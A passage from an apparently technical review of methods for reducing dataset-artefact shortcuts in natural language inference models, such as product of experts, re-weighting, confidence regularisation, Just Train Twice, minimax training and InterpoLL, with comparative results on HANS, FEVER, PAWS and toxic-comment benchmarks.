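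He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, arrived at the same method from another direction. They train a biased classifier first, fix its parameters, and then train a second classifier so that the sum of the two models' scores gives the right answer. Adding scores before they become probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so this is a product of experts under the name of residual fitting. Their analysis rewrites the training objective as the usual log-likelihood plus an extra term for each example,

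R(x) = −log Σₖ b(k) · p(k).

Training maximises this term, which is large when the two models put their probability on different labels. If the biased classifier gives every label the same probability, the term has no effect. If the classifier is certain and right, the term cancels the usual gradient and the main model learns nothing from the example.

He and colleagues added a word to each SNLI hypothesis that often gave away the label during training but was random in the test. When the word matched the true label in 90% of training pairs, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy, while those trained by residual fitting lost at most about five. Like re-weighting, residual fitting needs counterexamples to the bias, because if the word matched the label in every training pair, the biased classifier would predict every label correctly and leave no gradient to train the main model.

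### Where the corrections fail

Clark and colleagues compared re-weighting and the product on three altered versions of MNLI, each with an added token that predicts the label in training but is random in the test. In the "Indicator" version, the token names the correct label 80% of the time. In the "Excluder" version, it names the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules out the label it names. The figures are accuracies on the test with random tokens. "Unbiased training" means the tokens were random during training too.

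| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Re-weighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Unbiased training | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Re-weighting recovers little on Excluder, where its weights are nearly uniform. The product does well there because it uses all of the bias-only model's probabilities, including the low one for the label that the token rules out.

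The "Dependent" version breaks the product's independence assumption. In 80% of the pairs, the first token usually indicates the correct label and the hypothesis ends in "0". In the other 20%, the first token is random and the hypothesis ends in "1". The bias-only model reads only the first token, so it is equally confident in both cases. The main model also has access to the final token, and it learns that the bias-only model is probably wrong when that token is "1". To correct the combined prediction, training pushes the main model's own prediction away from the label the first token indicates. When tested alone, the main model gave that label an average probability of 22.5%, although about 33% would have been fair.

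Word overlap could cause the same over-correction in real data. In many of MNLI's counterexamples to the overlap shortcut, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A main model can learn that the overlap features are misleading in such cases and compensate for the bias-only model instead of ignoring it.

Clark and colleagues' answer is the learned-mixin, which lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each example:

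p̂ = softmax( log p + g(x) · log b ).

The model computes the factor g(x), which is never negative, from its own internal representation of the example. On Dependent, g was almost exactly 0 when the hypothesis ended in "1" and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The over-correction disappeared.

However, the main model can also learn the bias itself and set g close to zero for every input, which reduces the method to ordinary training. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty, w · H(softmax(g(x) · log b)), where w is a strength the experimenter has to choose and H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. The penalty is smallest when the bias-only part makes a definite prediction, so it encourages larger values of g.

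### What the methods did on HANS

For HANS, Clark and colleagues built a bias-only model from features such as the share of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. They trained BERT eight times with each method. The last two columns show scores averaged over HANS's three heuristics.

| Training method | MNLI | HANS | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments |
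|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 62.4% | 98.4% | 26.4% |
| Re-weighting | 83.5% | 69.2% | 77.7% | 60.6% |
| Product | 83.0% | 67.9% | 64.7% | 71.2% |
| Learned-mixin | 84.3% | 64.0% | 98.1% | 29.9% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 84.0% | 66.2% | 96.1% | 36.2% |

Re-weighting has the best overall score, but the last two columns show that its gain of 34 points on non-entailments came with a loss of 21 on entailments. With the product, BERT got only 54% of the lexical overlap entailments right. It had largely stopped treating overlap as a sign of entailment, but had not become reliable at identifying which sentences entail each other. The older co-attention network mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. With the product, its accuracy on non-entailments rose from 3% to 32%, its accuracy on entailments fell from 98% to 75%, and its total reached only 54%.

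Part of the loss on entailments may come from how Clark and colleagues trained the bias-only model. They gave entailments half of the total weight, although only a third of MNLI's pairs are entailments. For a pair whose overlap is uninformative, such a model would give entailment 50% and the other two labels 25% each. For the combined answer to give each label a third, the main model would have to give entailment only 20%. Under re-weighting, entailments would have 25% of the weight among such pairs. Both methods would therefore make the main model favour "non-entailment", the product more strongly, which matches the order in the table.

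Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried a sharper form of re-weighting, the debiased focal loss:

ℓ = −(1 − b(y))^γ · log p(y).

With γ = 1, this is Clark and colleagues' re-weighting. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set γ to 2 by default, which squares the weights. On the toy dataset, the weights become 0.01 for easy pairs and 0.81 for counterexamples. Non-entailments then have 90% of the weight at high overlap, exactly reversing the original artefact, and the effective sample size drops from 360 to 123.

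The sharper weights still did well on HANS. Over four runs, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' BERT averaged 61.9% accuracy with ordinary training, 66.3% with a product of experts and 69.3% with the focal loss. Ordinary BERT answers "entailment" to nearly everything in HANS, so even training that pushes it too far towards "non-entailment" can raise its overall accuracy.

The focal loss was also tested on SNLI's "hard" pairs, those that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. It raised the accuracy of InferSent, an older and weaker sentence encoder than BERT, from 68.9% to 73.1% on the hard pairs, but lowered it from 84.2% to 73.5% on the full test set. BERT gained 2.5 points on the hard pairs and lost only 1.0 on the full test set.

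### Does it matter which bias is named?

If a correction works by removing a particular shortcut, using a bias-only model without access to word overlap should barely improve scores on HANS. Experiments have given conflicting results on this. He and colleagues used three biased classifiers: one used only the hypothesis, one used the sum of the word representations in each sentence, and one used hand-made features including overlap. The table gives BERT's F1 scores for the non-entailments in HANS.

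| Training method | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Residual fitting, hypothesis only | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Residual fitting, summed words | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Residual fitting, hand-made features | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

The hand-made features did best on the last two heuristics, as expected, but the hypothesis-only classifier, which has no information about overlap, gave the largest gain on the first. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a hypothesis-only model in their product of experts, however, BERT's accuracy on HANS fell slightly, from 61.9% to 60.4%.

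Longer training may explain some of the difference. He and colleagues trained BERT for eight passes over the data with residual fitting and four without it, because the debiased models converged slowly. Tu and colleagues had found that ordinary BERT keeps improving on HANS until about the tenth pass, so the four extra passes could have produced some of the gain regardless of which bias the team named. Some of the difference could also be due to chance, because BERT's results on lexical overlap vary so much from run to run.

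He and colleagues also tried correcting the bias by deleting every training pair that the biased classifier got right. With the hand-made features, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 51.7%. On HANS, its F1 scores were about 66 for non-entailments and 10 or less for entailments. A model that always answers "non-entailment" would score 66.7 and 0, so BERT had learned the opposite rule, treating word overlap as a sign of non-entailment.

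### Lower confidence instead of lower weight

All of these methods reduce what the main model learns from easy pairs. Most easy pairs are correct examples of the task, however, and they make up most of the dataset. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, keep every pair at full weight and change the answer that the model should give. Their method, confidence regularisation, has three steps:

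1. Train an ordinary "teacher" model on the dataset and record its probabilities t(k) for each training pair.
2. Flatten those probabilities according to β, the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label: s(k) = t(k)^(1−β) / Σⱼ t(j)^(1−β).
3. Train a new model of the same size to reproduce the flattened probabilities.

Suppose the teacher gives the correct label 99% on every pair in the toy dataset. On an easy pair β is 0.9, and the target for the correct label drops to 61%. On a counterexample β is 0.1, and the target stays at 98%. The new model still learns that the easy pair is an entailment, but with less confidence. Unlike very uneven weights, the flattening can never reverse the teacher's answer. For the same reason it cannot correct the teacher, so if the teacher failed to learn a counterexample, the new model learns the same mistake.

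Utama and colleagues used confidence regularisation to raise BERT's average on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%, while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.3%. Their own version of product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS. When they targeted hypothesis-only cues, confidence regularisation raised MNLI accuracy to 84.6%, while product of experts lowered it to 83.5%. But confidence regularisation corrected this bias less, scoring 78.3% on the hard MNLI pairs, compared with 79.8% for product of experts and 76.8% for ordinary BERT.

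### Effects on other weaknesses

A model that does better on HANS may do worse elsewhere. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT with Clark and colleagues' overlap weights and tested it on a range of challenge sets:

| Test | Ordinary BERT | Overlap weights |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8% | 69.2% |
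| Pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| Pairs in which surface patterns point to the wrong label | 73.9% | 70.6% |
| Pairs in which single words mislead | 65.4% | 64.8% |
| Premise and hypothesis exchanged | 82.6% | 81.8% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 85.6% | 87.0% |
| Length mismatch | 82.2% | 82.3% |
| MNLI | 83.5% | 84.2% |

The overlap weights lowered four scores, and the two largest drops were on tests of cues in single sentences. This fits the concern that balancing one feature can strengthen others. The average over four general NLI test sets also fell, from 58.0 to 56.8. Weights against a sentence-length artefact lowered the HANS score from 63.8% to 56.9%, a larger drop than the overlap weights caused on any other test.

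Corrections for different biases are difficult to combine. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the weights for overlap, hypothesis-only cues and length, BERT scored 54.6% on HANS, nine points below its score with ordinary training. Multiplying the three bias-only models together gave 61.5%. The best result, 72.5%, came from training three models, each with one set of weights, and combining their answers. Ensembles usually beat single models, so part of that gain may not come from the weights.

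Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had more success with a joint product for two biases, overlap and hypothesis-only cues. It reached 68.0% on HANS and 78.6% on the hard MNLI pairs, compared with 61.9% and 77.6% for ordinary BERT. The sentence-length model may have spoiled Liu and colleagues' combination, since a product against length alone lowered the HANS score to 59.5%.

### UNMASK

Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, uses a language model to name the artefacts. GPT-4o read 5,000 MNLI pairs without their labels, in batches of 40, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any sentence pair. One such line might check whether more than half of the shorter sentence's words also appear in the other. This produced 625 candidates. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

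A statistical filter then kept patterns that were associated with a label in one part of the data and also in a held-out part. Ravuru and Srivastava ranked these patterns by strength, frequency and precision, and took the top ten. The list includes three versions of word overlap for entailment, negation in the hypothesis for contradiction, and a long hypothesis for "neutral".

These are mostly the artefacts that researchers had already found by hand. That is encouraging, but the prompt mentions word overlap as an example of something the code could measure, and GPT-4o's training data may well have included papers about MNLI.

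The next stage tests whether a trained model uses a pattern. GPT-4o edits a pair to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The Python code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the edited pair without being given the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted NLI edits and agreed that 45 had kept their label.

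Ravuru and Srivastava then compare the classifier's predictions before and after the edit. They count a pattern as exploited if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by at least three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. For the three overlap patterns, the drop was 11 to 15 points. BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six.

The edits remove the patterns less cleanly than these numbers suggest. When several patterns occur in one pair, GPT-4o removes them together, so the drop is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. The code also checks only for words on its list. In one published example, the hypothesis denies that Nepal's temples take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version still contains a negation, now worded with "cannot" and "unknown", but the pattern counts as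 removed because "cannot" is not on the list.

After confirming the patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava built a bias-only model from them and trained BERT and RoBERTa three times each with several methods. One method adds inverse-probability weights, calculated for each combination of label and pattern, to the product of experts. The last three columns of the table show accuracy on non-entailments.

| Model and method | HANS | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
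|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 52.4% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| BERT, product | 63.8% | 54.3% | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| BERT, product and weights | 65.0% | 55.5% | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 74.5% | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% |
| RoBERTa, product | 78.0% | 88.4% | 36.4% | 52.0% |
| RoBERTa, product and weights | 78.6% | 90.2% | 39.8% | 55.2% |

BERT improved by 12.6 points. Its accuracy on entailments, inferred from the scores, fell only from about 99% to about 94%, so it had not just switched from one answer to the other. But it still got four out of five subsequence non-entailments wrong. RoBERTa gained 4.1 points and also missed most of the subsequence cases after the correction. With the product, the weights added about one point to BERT's score, well within the variation between runs.

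Uncorrected BERT scored between 61% and 64% on HANS in the experiments of Clark et al., Karimi Mahabadi et al., Utama et al. and Liu et al., but only 52.4% in Ravuru and Srivastava's. Ravuru and Srivastava's best corrected BERT therefore scored only slightly higher than the other teams' uncorrected models.

One experiment tested whether UNMASK's discovery stage is worthwhile by replacing its patterns with the ten single words most strongly associated with a label. A product of experts based on those words brought BERT to 60.5% on HANS, although a list of single words cannot express overlap between two sentences. This is further evidence that either correcting for one artefact can improve results on another, or something else about the changed training helps. UNMASK's own patterns reached 63.8%, but the comparison is uncertain because the word list had only one run, and UNMASK's accuracy on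 lexical overlap non-entailments ranged from 37% to 75% across three runs.

### Toxic comments

Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the procedure on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Comments that mention certain groups of people are more often toxic there, so a classifier can learn to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity. Worst-group accuracy here is the lowest accuracy across 16 groups, each combining one of the two labels with one of eight identities, such as non-toxic comments that mention Muslims.

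Without any identity labels, UNMASK found patterns that covered six of the eight identities, missing "male" and "female". It also listed insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing those changed the models' predictions the most. Insults are directly relevant to whether a comment is toxic, so a correction that treats them as an artefact may discard useful information. Eisenstein gave a similar warning about words like "delicious" in reviews.

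The methods ranked differently on the toxic comments. The product of experts raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 66.0%, and adding weights lowered it to 64.7%. Retraining only the model's last layer on balanced groups reached 71.8%, though it had been no better than ordinary training on NLI. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the overlap shortcut in NLI is spread over patterns for all three labels, which a new last layer cannot separate, whereas identity terms are tied mainly to one label. RoBERTa, which had been far ahead of BERT on HANS, started three points behind it on the toxic comments.

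With the product of experts, the single-word list scored 69.3% and UNMASK's patterns scored 66.0%. Compared with the average of three simpler ways of finding features, UNMASK's patterns made BERT more accurate on non-toxic comments for all eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, and less accurate on toxic ones, by up to 5.9 points. The classifier would therefore wrongly flag fewer harmless comments that mention these groups but miss more of the abuse aimed at them. Its accuracy averaged 77.6% over the 16 combinations of identity and label, almost the same as ordinary BERT's 77.7%.

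### Training on the edited examples

Ravuru and Srivastava kept GPT-4o's edited pairs out of the training data, partly because such edits can introduce new artefacts. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, does train on edits. According to Ravuru and Srivastava, Jaimes finds suspicious two-word phrases in SNLI with a variant of local mutual information, then generates edited premises that change the correct label. The method combines these new counterexamples with balanced sampling, which on its own can only repeat the few that a dataset already has. Jaimes tested the approach on SNLI with a small model, ELECTRA-Small, and these tests do not measure how well it handles word overlap in HANS.

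### Tuning on the challenge set

Most of these methods have a setting that controls how strongly they correct for the bias, and researchers cannot find its best value from the training data. An in-distribution validation set has the same artefact, so tuning on it tends to result in too little correction. The usual solution would be to tune on a separate validation set without the artefact, but HANS does not have one.

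Clark and colleagues therefore chose the strength of the learned-mixin's entropy penalty on the test sets, which they call an important caveat. The best value varied from 0.005 on two of the synthetic datasets to 2.0 on a reading-comprehension test, so a value borrowed from another task could have been far off. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured the effect of such tuning by trying five values of γ for the focal loss and keeping the one that did best on HANS. Their HANS score rose from 69.3% to 72.0%, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.0% to 82.8%. The tuning accounted for more than a quarter of the total gain over ordinary BERT on HANS. Confidence regularisation avoids this particular problem because it has no such setting.

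Researchers can also build knowledge of the test into the bias-only model. Clark and colleagues' features for HANS include the subsequence heuristic, which HANS was built to test, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues added the constituent heuristic.

An experiment on reading comprehension indicates how much it can help to know the details of a bias in advance. Adversarial SQuAD adds to each passage a misleading sentence that shares many words with the question. Clark and colleagues' first bias-only model scored sentences by the words they shared with the question. Their second ignored pronouns and numbers, because the misleading sentences never repeat those from the question. With the learned-mixin and its penalty, this change raised the F1 score from 48.3 to 51.8, compared with 42.5 for ordinary training. Someone facing an unfamiliar artefact would not have known to exclude pronouns and numbers.

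## Experiments in which the bias is not named

Several teams have tried re-weighting without first identifying the artefact. They replace the hand-made bias-only model with an ordinary model that has learned too little because it saw few examples, has few parameters or stopped training early. Such a weak model tends to learn simple patterns first, so they train the main model with less weight on the examples the weak model gets right and more on those it gets wrong. The approach depends on the weak model's mistakes being mostly counterexamples to a shortcut, not just difficult or mislabelled pairs.

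### A model that has seen 2,000 examples

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, first checked that BERT learns an artefact before it learns the task. They planted one in MNLI by adding a number to the hypothesis in 30% of the pairs. In one version, the number encoded the correct label in 90% of those pairs and a wrong one in the rest. Early in training, BERT scored nearly 100% on test pairs where the number was always right and almost 0% on the same pairs with wrong numbers, so it was relying almost entirely on the number.

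A copy of BERT from this early stage could serve as a bias-only model, but its predictions were not confident enough. After one pass over 5,000 examples, BERT gave most of its answers a probability of only about 40%, close to the 33% of a random guess among three labels. If each pair were weighted by one minus the probability of the correct label, the weights would hardly differ. Three passes over 2,000 examples produced a model that was both biased and confident, scoring 98% on pairs with the right number and 8% on pairs with a wrong one.

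Real datasets have no planted number to check, so Utama and colleagues set two conditions for this "shallow" model. It should get 60% to 70% of the training examples it has not seen right, and more than 90% of its predictions should have a confidence above 0.9. Three passes over 2,000 examples met both conditions on MNLI, as did four passes over 500 examples on the Quora data. Since the conditions use only training data, this step needs no tuning on a challenge set.

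Any method that normally uses a bias-only model can then use the shallow model's probabilities instead. The table gives accuracies averaged over five runs, except for the "known bias" row, which comes from earlier papers.

| Training method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 61.5% | 85.6% | 63.1% |
| Re-weighting, known bias | 83.5% | 69.2% | 84.6% | 66.5% |
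| Re-weighting, shallow model | 81.4% | 68.6% | 87.2% | 65.6% |
| Re-weighting, shallow model, annealed | 82.3% | 69.7% | 87.1% | 65.5% |
| Confidence regularisation, shallow model | 83.9% | 67.7% | 87.9% | 66.1% |

Using the shallow model worked about as well on HANS as using features designed for word overlap, but it lowered the MNLI score by three points instead of one. Utama and colleagues think the drop was larger because the shallow model picks up several artefacts at once and so reduces the weight of more pairs. Their remedy, annealing, gradually flattens the shallow model's probabilities during training, which brings the weights closer together but leaves them well short of equal. On PAWS, letting the weights become equal by the end of training brought the scores back to those of ordinary BERT, so a model can still pick up a shortcut late in training.

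On PAWS, BERT's F1 score on non-duplicates rose from 17.6 to 69.9, while its score on duplicates fell from 48.7 to 43.7. Ordinary BERT answers "duplicate" to nearly every pair in PAWS. If 31% of the pairs are duplicates, as in the Quora part of PAWS, a coin flip would score about 58 on non-duplicates and 38 on duplicates. Most of the improvement therefore comes from no longer answering "duplicate" so often, and only a little from telling the pairs apart. On ordinary Quora pairs, the kind of data the model was trained for, the F1 score for duplicates fell from 87.9 to 75.7.

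A sample of 2,000 examples could easily be unrepresentative, so Utama and colleagues trained ten shallow models on different samples of MNLI. One learned nothing and guessed at random, which is easy to notice. The other nine consistently scored 79% to 85% on pairs that a simple overlap model gets right and 56% to 59% on pairs that it gets wrong. The gap was similar for hypothesis-only cues.

### A model that is too small

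Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, limit the weak model's size instead of its training data. Their "weak learner" is TinyBERT, which has about 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. It trains on all of MNLI and gets 67% of the development set right. On HANS, it gets 99.8% of the entailments and 0.4% of the non-entailments right, so it follows the overlap rule almost perfectly.

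To see what TinyBERT had learned, the team sorted 1,000 training pairs that it got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation. One such pair has a premise about Jon, who "stood in silence", and the hypothesis "Jon didn't say anything". In another 43% of the pairs, it had predicted "entailment" and the sentences had at least five words in common. So without instructions, TinyBERT had learned to rely on the two artefacts researchers had already identified by hand. However, the team sorted the pairs into known categories, which would not necessarily reveal an unknown artefact.

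Sanh and colleagues then trained BERT in a product of experts with TinyBERT. They also tried adding the ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.3, to recover some accuracy on ordinary data. The figures are averages over six runs.

| Training method | MNLI | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments | FEVER | Symmetric FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 85.6% | 55.1% |
| Product | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 82.0% | 60.0% |
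| Product plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 85.3% | 57.9% |

The product raised the overall HANS score from 62.4% to 68.8% but lowered MNLI accuracy by about three points. On FEVER, it gained 4.8 points on the symmetric test and lost 3.6 on the development set. Adding the ordinary loss restored most of the lost accuracy but removed roughly half of the gains on HANS non-entailments and symmetric FEVER.

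The weak learner has to be too weak to learn much of the task itself. When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a model of 41 million parameters, BERT got 97% of the HANS non-entailments right, but only 3% of the entailments and 28% of MNLI, which is worse than chance. The larger model had learned much of the task, so its correct answers no longer indicated a shortcut, and BERT was left to learn from what the weak learner had missed.

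### Training twice

Just Train Twice, or JTT, is simpler still. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe two stages:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way for a limited number of steps, and collect the training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a new model on the full dataset, with each of those examples repeated λ times.

The first stage must stop early, because a large model can eventually memorise the whole training set and make no mistakes. The choice of λ also matters. In the toy dataset, a first model that uses only overlap gets the 100 counterexamples wrong, and repeating them nine times (λ = 9) balances the labels at high overlap. With λ = 6, entailments still have 60% of the weight there. With λ = 20 they have only 31%, which reverses the artefact. The right λ depends on how strong the artefact is, which nobody has measured.

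Liu and colleagues therefore choose both settings on a small validation set in which people have labelled the groups, such as comments that mention a particular religion. They found these labels essential. JTT doesn't need artefact labels in the training data, but someone still has to know what the artefact is to label the validation set.

Across two image datasets and two text datasets, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2. One of the four was MNLI, but the shortcut studied there was negation, not word overlap. The evidence on HANS comes from other teams. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, JTT raised BERT's HANS score from 52.4% to 58.2%, a smaller gain than their product of experts produced. It also lowered the MNLI-trained model's accuracy on SNLI from 80.1% to 75.4%. They could not use JTT on toxic comments because ordinary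 BERT made mistakes on only about 3% of them, too few for the second stage to work.

### A second network that sets the weights

JTT fixes its weights after the first stage, although the examples that the main model finds difficult change as it learns. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, update the weights throughout. A second, much smaller network g reads each pair and its label and outputs a weight. The main model f tries to lower the weighted loss, and g tries to raise it:

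min over f, max over g of Σ g(xᵢ, yᵢ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The second network can raise the loss only by giving more weight to the kinds of pair that f still gets wrong. Its input for each pair is an average of word representations, which limits its ability to single out individual examples. BERT first trains normally for three passes so that it learns the shortcuts and its losses are informative. Starting the re-weighting much earlier or later gave lower scores on HANS.

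Minimax training raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.6% to 72.8% and lowered it on MNLI from 84.4% to 83.6%. Accuracy rose 7.4 points on symmetric FEVER and fell 0.3 points on the development set. It rose 17.7 points on PAWS and fell 2.9 points on the Quora data. Larger models also improved, with RoBERTa-large, for example, going from 74.9% to 79.1% on HANS.

Minimax training improves scores on HANS and symmetric FEVER more than the shallow model or TinyBERT does, although its weights are mild. Korakakis and Vlachos add 1 to every weight so that easy pairs still count, and the weights they print range from 1.13 to 3.69, a ratio of about 3.3. Balancing the labels of the MNLI pairs with complete overlap would take a ratio of about 8.3, so minimax training does not work by balancing the labels exactly. The weights do matter, since swapping the largest with the smallest lowered the HANS score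 to 59.6%, below that of ordinary training.

Two of the pairs with high weights are "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", paired with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", and "Of course, we never rejected people for being too flaky", paired with "We rejected people for being flaky". Both contradict the overlap rule, but a model can also classify the second correctly by using the fact that only the premise contains a negation, so extra weight on that pair teaches the model less about word order.

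### Removing the easy examples

Filtering is a form of re-weighting in which the removed examples get a weight of zero. AFLite, which Sakaguchi and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains several models on small parts of a dataset to identify easy examples, and then removes those examples.

In the toy dataset, removing every pair that the overlap rule gets right would leave only the 100 counterexamples, in which high overlap always means "non-entailment". A filter would have to stop after removing 800 of the 900 easy pairs, which would leave a balanced set of 200. Weighting the full dataset keeps more information, giving an effective sample size of 360.

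Korakakis and Vlachos tested this by leaving out the added 1, so that their second network could set weights to zero. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 80.1% on MNLI and from 72.8% to 69.9% on HANS. Training on the easy examples evidently helps the model even where the shortcut fails.

### Weights from word counts

*Less Learn Shortcut* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2022) identifies biased examples using counts instead of a weak model. The method assumes that the artefact consists of single words but does not require anyone to list them. In the study of Chinese question pairs, a word is considered biased if it occurs at least three times and at least 80% of its examples have the same label. The method scores each example that contains biased words by how one-sided those words are, and gives higher-scoring examples lower weights.

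The word-based weights raised the HANS score of BERT trained on SNLI from 57.7% to 59.3% without lowering its accuracy on SNLI. Training a second time on "forgotten" examples, which the model had once classified correctly and later got wrong, did better, at 61.5%. On MNLI, the word-based weights had almost no effect (52.0% to 52.2%), because only 0.25% of the training examples contain a biased word by this definition.

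Another weakness of the formula is that it reduces the weight of counterexamples as much as that of pairs that fit the pattern, because the score depends on a word's most common label and not on the example's own label. Word overlap also affects the score only indirectly, so one would expect a small effect on HANS.

### Mixing instead of weighting

InterpoLL, a newer method, keeps every example at full weight and changes its internal representation. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first use TinyBERT to divide the training data into examples it gets right (the "majority") and examples it gets wrong (the "minority"). Whenever a majority example *i* comes up in training, the method picks a random minority example *j* with the same label and mixes their representations:

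z = (1 − λ) · enc(xᵢ) + λ · enc(xⱼ).

Here enc(x) is the list of numbers the main model uses to represent a pair before classifying it, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. For example, an entailment with high overlap might be mixed with one with little overlap. The label is still correct, but overlap is now a less reliable sign of it, which should make the model rely more on features that the two pairs share.

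Korakakis and colleagues compared InterpoLL with their own runs of the earlier methods, five for each:

| Training method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric FEVER | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% | 62.4% | 88.4% | 55.9% | 90.2% | 33.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1% | 71.8% | 87.1% | 62.3% | 89.3% | 52.5% |
| Weak learner | 83.8% | 71.8% | 85.6% | 62.1% | 88.3% | 53.2% |
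| Minimax | 83.5% | 72.4% | 85.3% | 62.6% | 87.9% | 53.8% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 87.8% | 68.7% | 89.8% | 56.9% |

The three weighting methods are within about a point of each other on every challenge set, so how a method finds and weights the hard examples seems to matter little. InterpoLL did better on all three sets and lost less than a point on ordinary data. Its PAWS score is still lower than the roughly 69% a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

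The direction of the mixing matters, since adding majority features to minority examples raised accuracy on MNLI but lowered it on HANS. The method does not need TinyBERT. When BERT's own mistakes after two passes defined the minority, the HANS score was 75.3%. The method also raised the HANS score of GPT-2 large, a model built to generate text, from 70.8% to 77.4%.

Work from 2026 has moved further from simple weights, without clearly better results on word overlap. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), for example, trains a model against adversaries added one at a time. It reports that the HANS score fell from 59.0% to 56.6% with the first adversary and reached 62.3% with six. A single adversary trained for the same number of steps did equally well. A product of experts with hand-made overlap features scored 69.8% in the same comparison, so knowing the artefact in advance was still a large advantage.

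*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) weights examples by their gradients instead of their losses. An example gets less weight if its gradient points away from a reference direction that represents general reasoning, or if most of the gradient comes from the tokens of the final answer, which suggests that the model is learning the answer rather than how to work it out. The method also alters the gradients, because a lower weight shrinks a harmful update but doesn't change its direction.

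### Do the weights waste good data?

All the weak-model methods treat an example as suspect if a weak model gets it right. In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) object that the main model may get the same example right for a better reason. In one MNLI pair, the biased model relied mostly on the word "never" to predict a contradiction. Ordinary BERT also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis, which are relevant to the answer.

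To measure how often this happens, they took the examples that both models classify correctly, removed one word at a time, and recorded how much each removal changed each model's score for the correct label. The similarity between the two models' lists of changes indicates whether the models relied on the same words. Two people judged 1,000 examples by eye, and their judgements agreed closely with the similarity scores.

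In MNLI, BERT handled 32% of these examples differently from the biased model, both when the biased model was TinyBERT and when it was a model that reads only the hypothesis. In FEVER, the share was about a third with a claim-only model and close to half with TinyBERT. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that reducing the weight of such examples wastes training data. The mismatch was most common for entailments and supported claims, so they suggest reducing the weights of those examples less.

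They also note that a model which uses different words may be using a different shortcut, so not all of these examples are necessarily good. The finding counts heavily against the weights if they are meant to remove examples that teach nothing, but less so if they are meant to undo selection bias. In that case, an easy pair gets a low weight because the dataset has too many pairs of its kind, regardless of how the model handles it. The weighting still wastes data by shrinking the effective sample size, which may explain the lost accuracy on MNLI. The selection-bias defence is also weaker for the weak-model methods than for weights for a known feature, because the weak-model methods are not based on a selection model.

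Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, turned the objection into a method. For every training example, they use gradients to estimate how much each token contributes to the two models' answers, and calculate the similarity ρ, between 0 and 1. The loss is then a mixture:

loss = ρ* · (product-of-experts loss) + α · (1 − ρ*) · (ordinary loss).

Here α sets the strength of the ordinary loss, and ρ* is an adjusted version of ρ. The product of experts reduces an example's influence if the two models rely on the same tokens, but the main model learns from it in the ordinary way if they rely on different ones. The adjustment brings ρ* close to 1 when the combined prediction is badly wrong, so the product of experts is applied to counterexamples regardless of the similarity.

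| Training method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7% | 62.9% |
| Product with TinyBERT | 81.1% | 68.0% |
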